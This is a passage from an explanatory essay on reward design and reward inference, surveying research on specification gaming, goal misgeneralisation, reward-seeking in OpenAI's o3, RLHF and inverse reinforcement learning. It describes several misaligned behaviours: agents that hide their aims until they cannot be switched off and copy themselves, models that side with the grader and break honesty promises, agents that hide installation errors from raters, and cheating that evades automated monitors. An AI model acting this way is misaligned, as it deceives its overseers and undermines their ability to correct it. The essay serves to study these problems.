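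In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40 percent of patients with good blood pressure, A helps half and B helps everyone. Among the others, each treatment helps a third, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that corrects blood pressure. The AI may believe that good blood pressure makes B work, or that the patients who have it respond well for some other reason. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both match every observed frequency. Under one, B would now help 80 percent of patients and A 20 percent. Under the other, B would help 40 percent and A 80 percent. An observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

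Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change like this one. If the AI has no information about the change except that it happened, the observer can't rule out any decision. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities, as it does for rewards. The possibilities widen if the AI pursues a goal that only resembles the one the observer measures.

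This limit applies to predicting another agent, not directly to a machine that adopts an inferred reward as its own. Such a machine plans with its own model of the world, so it doesn't need an estimate of what the demonstrator would expect from the second drug. Inferring the reward still requires correct assumptions about what she believed during the demonstrations, because wrong ones would distort it.

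## Whether rewards that arise from the environment match what their designers want

An inferred reward may fail in a new environment, but it is at least based on something a person did. When a reward arises through selection or experience, it depends on what worked in the environment where it formed. That process doesn't direct the reward toward human values unless a designer manages to put those values into the score. The reward can differ from the designer's objective, and the agent can also end up pursuing something other than its reward.

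### Byrnes's case against grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton proposed that a neural network should build an assistant's reward from measurements such as heart rate and exam results, and that user feedback should adjust how the network combines them. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the resulting agent would not care whether people live or die, and would cooperate only as long as doing so benefited it. Byrnes has worked full-time for years on aligning such agents, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that they are the likely future of AI.

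His first objection is specification gaming, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish might gather money and copy itself in case the money and copies prove useful, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

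The second objection is goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even if the reward function is right. An agent can't collect the reward for a plan before carrying it out, so it judges plans by a learned estimate of their value. Training makes this estimate accurate in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the estimate may be wrong. The reward that follows usually corrects it, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

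Byrnes finds the clearest examples in people. An addictive drug would be very rewarding, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to fit what they value. This seems sensible from the alcoholic's point of view, but a programmer who relied on a reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to change its own rewards.

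Programmers already deal with both problems by trial and error. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and then fail abruptly. An agent that plans well enough will take into account that its programmers might switch it off, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It may then behave well until they can no longer switch it off. There may be earlier warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he fears that programmers would train these away and believe they had solved the problem.

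This part of the argument applies only to an agent that knows about its programmers, has goals beyond the current task and can plan around interference. An agent without these traits can have a very bad reward and still be easy to repair. Byrnes claims that the research Silver and Sutton recommend would produce agents with all three.

### Whether feedback would correct the reward

Silver and Sutton argue that feedback would correct a bad reward before it did much harm. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and says that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. He and Sutton also argue that learning from the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it, and such delays may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

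Byrnes replies that feedback is one more signal an agent can manipulate. If the reward rises when users are happy, the agent can gain by forcing people to report that they are happy, or by altering them so that they are. Byrnes calls a set of 100 adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit", because adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward the system can choose is dangerous.

Suppose the system can adjust only the weights on steps and sleep. On a normal day, the trackers record 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep. If the agent uses the paint shaker and drugs the user, they record 50,000 steps and 14 hours. The second day earns more reward under any positive weights, so feedback that keeps both weights positive cannot make the normal day score higher. A negative weight on steps would give the agent a reason to keep the user still, and a negative weight on sleep would give it a reason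 to keep the user awake.

The network that Silver and Sutton describe is more flexible than this, and could learn to give a low reward for tampering with a tracker. But it would need feedback on such cases, and an agent that gained from tampering would have a reason to hide it from the user. Byrnes thinks that a learned reward changes the form of specification gaming without ending it. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and admits that he may have misread Silver and Sutton's vague sketch.

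The slowness of physical trials would give people more time to notice a bad reward, which is useful if the signs are visible. It would help much less against an agent that hides its aims, and an agent can copy itself to another computer without a physical trial. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger more directly, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main advantage of their agents.

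Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since people are capable and, in many cases, kind. But he complains that nobody has written one down yet.

### A reward that a search found and a button broke

Nobody has built the agents that Byrnes and Silver disagree about, but a small experiment can test part of their dispute. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether a reward selected for its usefulness would withstand a shortcut that was absent during selection. Metoyer published the search protocol and all planned tests on 28 October 2026, before the search began.

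The agents lived in small grid worlds and had four needs: to see a new view, to pick up an object, to drop one, and to open or close something. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the homeostatic reward based on hunger and thirst, the agents earned a reward, on top of the task reward, for reducing a drive:

drive = sum over the four needs of weight × need²

Each need had a weight, an amount by which the right event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back, so there were twelve numbers to search over. An algorithm modelled loosely on evolution tried 120 combinations, and a random search tried another 120. Metoyer trained agents with each combination on two tasks, three times per task. Including extra runs for the finalists, this took 1,560 training runs.

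Both of these tasks involved picking up a key and opening a door. The new task, which was not used in the search, had several closed doors, with the key in a side room. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, so an agent that learns earlier scores higher. Each figure is an average of 20 fresh runs.

| Reward added to the task reward | New task | First search task | Second search task |
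|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Best needs from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Best needs from the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Needs that Metoyer designed by hand | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The needs found by the evolutionary search clearly helped on the new task, although the agent was succeeding reliably by the end of only 4 of the 20 runs. The hand-designed needs did better on that task, but Metoyer had set them to reward the events that mattered, picking up a key and opening the locked door. On the second search task, where the hand-designed needs counted the same general events as the other rewards, they did much worse than the rewards found by the search.

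Metoyer then trained new agents on the first search task and made one normally useless action set all four needs to zero. The weights the evolutionary search had chosen add up to about 2.56, so using this reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64, the most the needs can give in one episode. Because this number was positive, Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse. The average success rate fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 of agents with no added reward.

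Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would, so they were not simply pressing it all the time. The formula suggests a different explanation. Under the winning reward, only the need for new views grows back, so after a reset the agents gain nothing from picking up the key or opening the door for the rest of the episode. The agents received almost the same total reward from the needs in both conditions, 0.637 per episode with the reset and 0.592 without, but with the reset they could collect it without making any progress.

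This case shows that selecting a reward for usefulness doesn't automatically protect it from new shortcuts. It doesn't show how common such shortcuts are, because Metoyer added this one deliberately and attached no penalty to it. It is also only a partial test of Byrnes's argument, because these agents failed to learn their task, while he worries about agents that learn very well. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search. This might work, because a reward whose weights summed to less than zero would penalize an early reset, but the experiment did not test it, and designers can't include exploits they haven't foreseen.

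### Evolution as evidence

Natural selection has carried out a far larger search of this kind, and human drives are among its results. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) analyse selection as a process in which a population learns about its environments, in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*. They prove that selection is, in the long run, an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face. But the information it gains is about past environments, and a population that is still gaining it has lower fitness than one that already has it.

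Human drives helped people reproduce under ancestral conditions, but few people try to have as many descendants as they can. A strong taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce. The desire for sex led to children before there was reliable contraception, but people can now satisfy it without having any.

On a pessimistic reading, this shows that selection doesn't pass on its objective. Evolution selected for leaving descendants for billions of years, and the most intelligent creatures it produced mostly want other things. Designers who select agents for being helpful might likewise get agents that want whatever correlated with helpfulness during training. The optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues makes this less surprising, because a limited learner often does better with a reward that differs from the objective. A good search should then produce a gap between the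 two, and this gap becomes dangerous when the environment changes or the learner becomes less limited.

On an optimistic reading, selection also produced creatures that care about one another. Byrnes points out that working adults could band together, get rid of their retired parents and pets, and take what the parents own. They don't want to, because they like having their parents and pets around. He thinks more than 95 percent of people have innate drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. So a reward function can produce a very capable agent that still cares about others who are of no use to it.

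The optimistic reading shows that such an outcome is possible but gives a designer little reason to expect it. Neither kindness nor contraception was a target of natural selection. Kindness presumably spread because our ancestors depended on their families and groups, and an agent that learns from step counts and exam results has no such history. According to Byrnes, nobody knows how the brain's reward function produces these social drives. He suspects that it responds partly to a person's thoughts and not only to events, which would make it very different from the signals Silver and Sutton list.

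Designers have some advantages over natural selection. They can choose the environments, look inside an agent, and stop and retrain it, whereas selection could only favour some genes over others. Evolution is also a single case, so it can't show how often a search for useful rewards produces creatures that care about others.

### Language models that side with their grader

Language models provide more direct evidence. Companies now train them with reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The program that scores the answers, called the grader, takes the place of the environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training teaches a model reward-seeking, which means pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want.

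A model that follows its grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows its users, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader and the users. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. If both copies write code in the style they were taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

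Describing only one side's preference did not work. For example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers tested the paired method on three models whose aims they had set. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which model aimed to please the grader, which the users and which the leadership.

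The researchers then applied the method to different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. A late stage broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early stage, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

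The 87 percent is close to how often the late-stage model broke its promise before it learned anything about the grader, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. The drop to 9 percent is more revealing because it shows that the model could keep its promise, and usually did when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests strengthened this tendency, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be difficult to remove. Developers normally correct a wrong aim by adding training examples on which that aim earns less reward. But a model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward on those examples too, and a penalty may only teach it what the grader dislikes.

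The measurements apply only to the tasks tested and to intermediate stages of training, not to the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This suggests that training on checked answers doesn't always produce reward-seekers. It doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because it was one person's course project and the two training runs differed in many ways.

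### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The difference may be due to how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

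Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that suits only that kind of task or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each success makes the strategy behind it 1.1 times as common, and the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than the habit. After 100 successes on a single kind of task, both have grown by the same factor of about 13,800, so the general strategy is still a thousand times rarer. If the 100 successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each habit is reinforced only ten times and grows by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy is reinforced all 100 times and becomes about five times as common as any one habit.

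The essay *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and also finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at first. Both calculations assume that success on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy on all the others, which may not be true of real models.

Reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants both work on most tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour one over the other. Tasks where the grader is wrong favour reward-seeking, because a model gets more reward on them by following the grader than by following the user. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI's motivations from both what its training selects for and how likely each way of thinking was to begin with. A model that has learned from human text may start with a strong tendency to help, which is one reason Byrnes worries less about today's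 language models than about agents that learn almost everything from reward.

Training can also spread traits that the grader never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average trait = covariance of growth and trait ÷ average growth

where growth is the factor by which training makes an answer more or less common. Suppose half of a model's answers are cheerful, and the cheerful ones happen to be correct more often. If training makes them 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times, the cheerful share rises from 50 to 60 percent, although the grader checks only correctness. In a small simulation, traits that went along with high-quality actions became more common, and those that went along with poor ones became rarer. If no action had the trait in the first place, nothing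 changed. This is the same process that gave people a taste for sugar, and it means that inspecting the grader isn't enough to predict what a model will be like after training.

Developers can still test and repair models, and language models offer the best evidence so far on how well this works. Byrnes predicted, in a reply to a comment on his 2025 essay, that AI companies would very soon correct o3's lying and cheating without any new ideas. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models were still cheating in October 2026, in more varied and sophisticated ways as they became more capable. One reason is that developers often use an automated monitor to catch and penalise cheating, which can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. This failure is less dramatic than the one Byrnes expects,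 because it requires only an imperfect monitor, not a model that plans to resist repair.

Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn from the cheating a monitor catches, but storing what it learns in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

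## What reward inference has achieved in language models

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks that a program can't check, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and infer a reward function from their choices. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the most widely used form of reward inference. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), developers have used it or its variants for ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude.

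### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better of two.
2. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts this network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour.

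Step 2 needs a behavioural model of the raters. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, where r is the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model for a choice between two options. Suppose someone asks for directions to the Shop, and a language model can give a short correct answer, a rambling correct one or a wrong one. Raters prefer the short answer to the rambling one 75 percent of the time, which implies a difference in reward of ln 3 = 1.1. They prefer the rambling answer to the wrong one 90 percent of the time, which implies a difference of ln 9 = 2.2. The formula predicts they would prefer the short answer to the wrong one 96 percent of the time, although no rater has compared those two.

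For step 3, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the best policy under the penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the three answers.

| Answer | Reward | Original share | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3.3 | 20% | 63% | 85% |
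| Rambling and correct | 2.2 | 30% | 31% | 14% |
| Wrong | 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

Like maximum-entropy IRL, RLHF fits the reward that makes human choices most probable. But raters judge answers instead of demonstrating the task, so they do not need to be able to write a good answer themselves. Comparisons can also show how bad different mistakes are, which flawless demonstrations mostly do not.

### What comparisons leave open

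Adding 100 to the reward model's scores for all three answers would change neither the predicted choices nor the trained policy. Lang and colleagues point out that if people could compare every possible course of events with every other, their choices would determine all returns except for a single added constant. Raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has a separate unknown constant. Adding these constants is another case of potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state.

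The constants are harmless if the model only chooses between answers to one prompt. They matter if someone compares scores across prompts, such as by showing users only answers that score above 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparing learned rewards is meaningful only for items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. A reward model still scores any answer to any prompt, but the constants in those scores come from how the network happens to generalise.

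The Bradley-Terry formula was designed for a fixed set of competitors who meet repeatedly, like chess players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the classical guarantees do not carry over directly to reward models, because one network has to score all pairs of prompt and answer. Most of those pairs never appear in the data.

The formula also assumes that raters are noisy but not biased. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from the assumption that the difference in quality between two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Suppose the short directions are better by 1.1, but raters are impressed by length and overrate the rambling answer by 1.5. They then choose the short answer only 40 percent of the time. The reward model can fit these choices perfectly, but it will then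 score the rambling answer higher. More comparisons only make the wrong ranking more certain, which is the difficulty Christiano described in 2015.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also go wrong because they don't see everything the model did. Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that installs two software packages while the rater sees only a log. The agent can install the second package openly, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

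Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, because the user takes longer to discover it. Skipping the package is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 percent chance that the agent skipped the package, so the rater values that outcome at −0.8.

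| What the agent does | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.8 |
| Installs it openly | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 4.6 |

RLHF learns the values in the last column, so it trains the agent to hide errors. It would avoid this only if the rater believed that more than 62.5 percent of silent logs hid a failure. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for this behavior, in which the agent's work looks better than it is and so earns the agent more reward.

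Too much suspicion from the rater causes the opposite problem, overjustification. If a successful installation normally prints no message and the rater suspects that the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. They prove that when the log depends only on what happened, any policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best shows at least one of these faults, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best to the rater.

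One remedy is to model what raters believe and use that to interpret their choices. This does not always work, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices determine only the average of their values. They are consistent with 10 for both, but also with 30 for a success with errors hidden and −10 for a success without hiding them. An agent that learned the second pair of values would hide errors. Lang and colleagues tested both approaches in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

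They also prove that if no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results for demonstrations, but the condition is demanding, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a belief by how strongly the rater thinks certain features are present. If a robot hand only seems to grasp a ball, the program attributes the rater's approval to grasping, not to the movement that actually took place. That work is theoretical, but the problem has also appeared in experiments. Lang and colleagues cite studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour emerged when raters saw only part of the work or had little time.

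### Rewards from expert answers

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, but good answers to many tasks already exist, such as on question-and-answer websites. Developers usually use these answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an expert's answer. This is behavioural cloning, and the model's mistakes can compound as they do in other uses of that method.

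Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this method into IRL by adding one term to the quantity that training minimises:

−log π(*a* | *s*) + λ × [log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ*v*(*s′*)]²

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the expert's next token, and *s′* is the text with that token added. The expression in square brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula assigns to the token at a temperature of 1. The extra term so favours policies that a small reward can explain, and setting λ = 0 leaves only ordinary imitation. Training still needs only the expert's text. For the largest T5 model in the study, with about 3 billion parameters, an update took 1.36 seconds instead of 1.03.

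The method improved performance slightly on summarising, translation and school mathematics, and it made the T5 models' answers noticeably more varied. The researchers also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked quality, using a version of the method that also learned from some of the model's own output. For summaries, the rank correlation between the inferred rewards and a standard score was about 0.64, compared with −0.05 for ordinary imitation. It was 0.43 for translation but just 0.17 for mathematics, perhaps because the official mathematics score depends only on the final number. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so these correlations don't show that people would agree with the reward.

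Cai and colleagues used expert answers to train models to reason before answering. Their method adapts the adversarial game between a policy and a reward network, with a single language model in both roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers. As the critic, it compares its own answer with the expert's and either picks which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns reward when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's. In an earlier version, the critic judged each answer alone, but as the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable.

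The researchers tested the method on general mathematics problems, poetry and Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown, and the table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks.

| Training | Countdown solved | Mathematics solved | Poems that beat the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
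| Reward inferred from expert answers | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from a program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

The inferred reward nearly matched the checker on the puzzle but fell well short of it on mathematics. Poetry is the task that most needs an inferred reward, but another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, so that result depends on how GPT-5 rates poetry.

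Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward for the reasoning itself. A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text might learn to recognise style, so they also gave it model solutions that reached the expert's final answer as good examples, and expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad ones. The best version of the inferred reward beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On school mathematics, one model solved 85.8 percent of problems with the inferred reward, compared with 70.1 percent with imitation. The same model solved 38.4 percent when the critic scored every token instead of only the last one.

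Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without a checker, which is true of the reasoning steps. But for a mathematics problem, comparing final answers with the expert's comes close to checking them, so this comparison may explain part of the method's success.

Their results on transfer are stronger evidence for IRL. A reward inferred on one task helped pick the best of 16 solutions on another in all 12 combinations they tried, sometimes raising accuracy by more than 10 points. The reward could also locate mistakes. When the researchers changed one number or operation in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in one critic's reward came within a token of the change 65.8 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent by chance.

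The critics are large networks, so people cannot read the inferred reward as they could read Abbeel and Ng's driving weights. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write the reward as program code that explains expert behaviour. So far they have applied this method to simulated robots, simple grid worlds and phone apps.

### Inferring the rewards behind trained models

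IRL can also treat a language model as the demonstrator. Its developers know the reward they used in training, but not what the model has learned from it. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether IRL could recover a known reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the original models and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher.

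The inferred rewards classified 84.2 percent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 percent. The researchers then used these rewards to train the original models again. The smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, slightly below the 6.7 percent reached with the true reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7 percent to about 22 percent with either reward.

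These figures overstate the power of the inference. The researchers chose the pairs by toxicity, so they already knew what they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular aim could not choose such pairs. Accuracy also doesn't identify a single reward. Of the 60 rewards the program produced in one run, eight classified sentences about equally well, but some strongly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But for an auditor it is a problem, because the model's behaviour does not show which reward, if any, describes the model.

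In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) make the ambiguity explicit by using Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over rewards, which they update in rounds. They also test the result by adding irrelevant keywords to prompts. This should make a sound reward less certain, while one that has learned a shortcut becomes more certain. They report that training with the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true one. They treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but in their model more comparisons narrow the distribution even if the model's assumptions are wrong. The keyword test and the retraining are therefore more informative than the narrowing.

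Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs of outputs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They require a clearer difference in reward on these pairs and prove that this leaves fewer possible rewards. On detoxified models, they report that the inferred rewards were closer to the true one by the STARC distance, and that retraining with them worked nearly as well as retraining with the true reward. However, the method assumes that the trained model's output is always the better one in a pair, and when it is worse, the stricter requirement can exclude the true reward.

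All three studies rely on ordinary outputs, from which we cannot tell whether a model is averse to toxic language or seeks reward and expects its grader to dislike such language. Their main test was toxicity, which existing classifiers can measure. Nobody has yet shown that the approach can uncover an aim that a large model's developers did not know about.

### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

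Psychologists' models of human behaviour offer a more readable kind of inferred reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech in which a person has tasted a friend's cake and chooses among eight phrases, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". It describes the speaker as Boltzmann-rational, with this reward for each phrase:

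w₁ × truth conveyed + w₂ × pleasure given + w₃ × impression made

The third term measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. On a scale from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty), people trying to be informative projected 0.49, and people trying to be kind projected 0.37.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of commercial language models from early 2025. A small amount of reasoning before answering moved the projected balance about 0.23 towards honesty. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the language models in the expected directions, but much further than they shifted people. When told to make someone feel good, the language models appeared kind but gave little weight to either truth or the listener's actual pleasure. The researchers suggest this pattern is a signature of sycophancy.

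Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs that combined two open models, two sets of human or artificial preferences and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the choice of preference data, which suggests that RLHF does not simply copy its raters' values into a model. They cite work by Christian and colleagues (2026) that traces similar biases in reward models to the language models that developers built them from. Part of what looks like a reward inferred from people may therefore come from the text the network was first trained on.

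This method infers only three weights, which leaves much less ambiguity than inferring a neural network. But it can describe a language model only in terms of truth, pleasure and impression, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe it better. The test also covers only a choice among eight phrases, which is far simpler than an ordinary conversation.

### What developers rely on

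Developers now use inferred rewards alongside other methods. Cai and colleagues describe rewards from checkable results as the standard way to teach models to reason, mainly in mathematics and programming. Bou and colleagues say RLHF and related methods are still the dominant way to align models with human values. No program can check the answers in analytical writing, open-ended research and much everyday conversation, so the reward has to come from some form of judgement.

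OpenAI's 2026 report on goblins and its Model Spec show that the company uses both reward signals and written principles. Outsiders cannot tell from them how much of a model's behaviour comes from human comparisons, checked results or the principles.

IRL from expert answers has played a much smaller role so far. The reasoning experiments by Cai, Fanconi and their colleagues used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues list larger models and interpretable rewards among future work.
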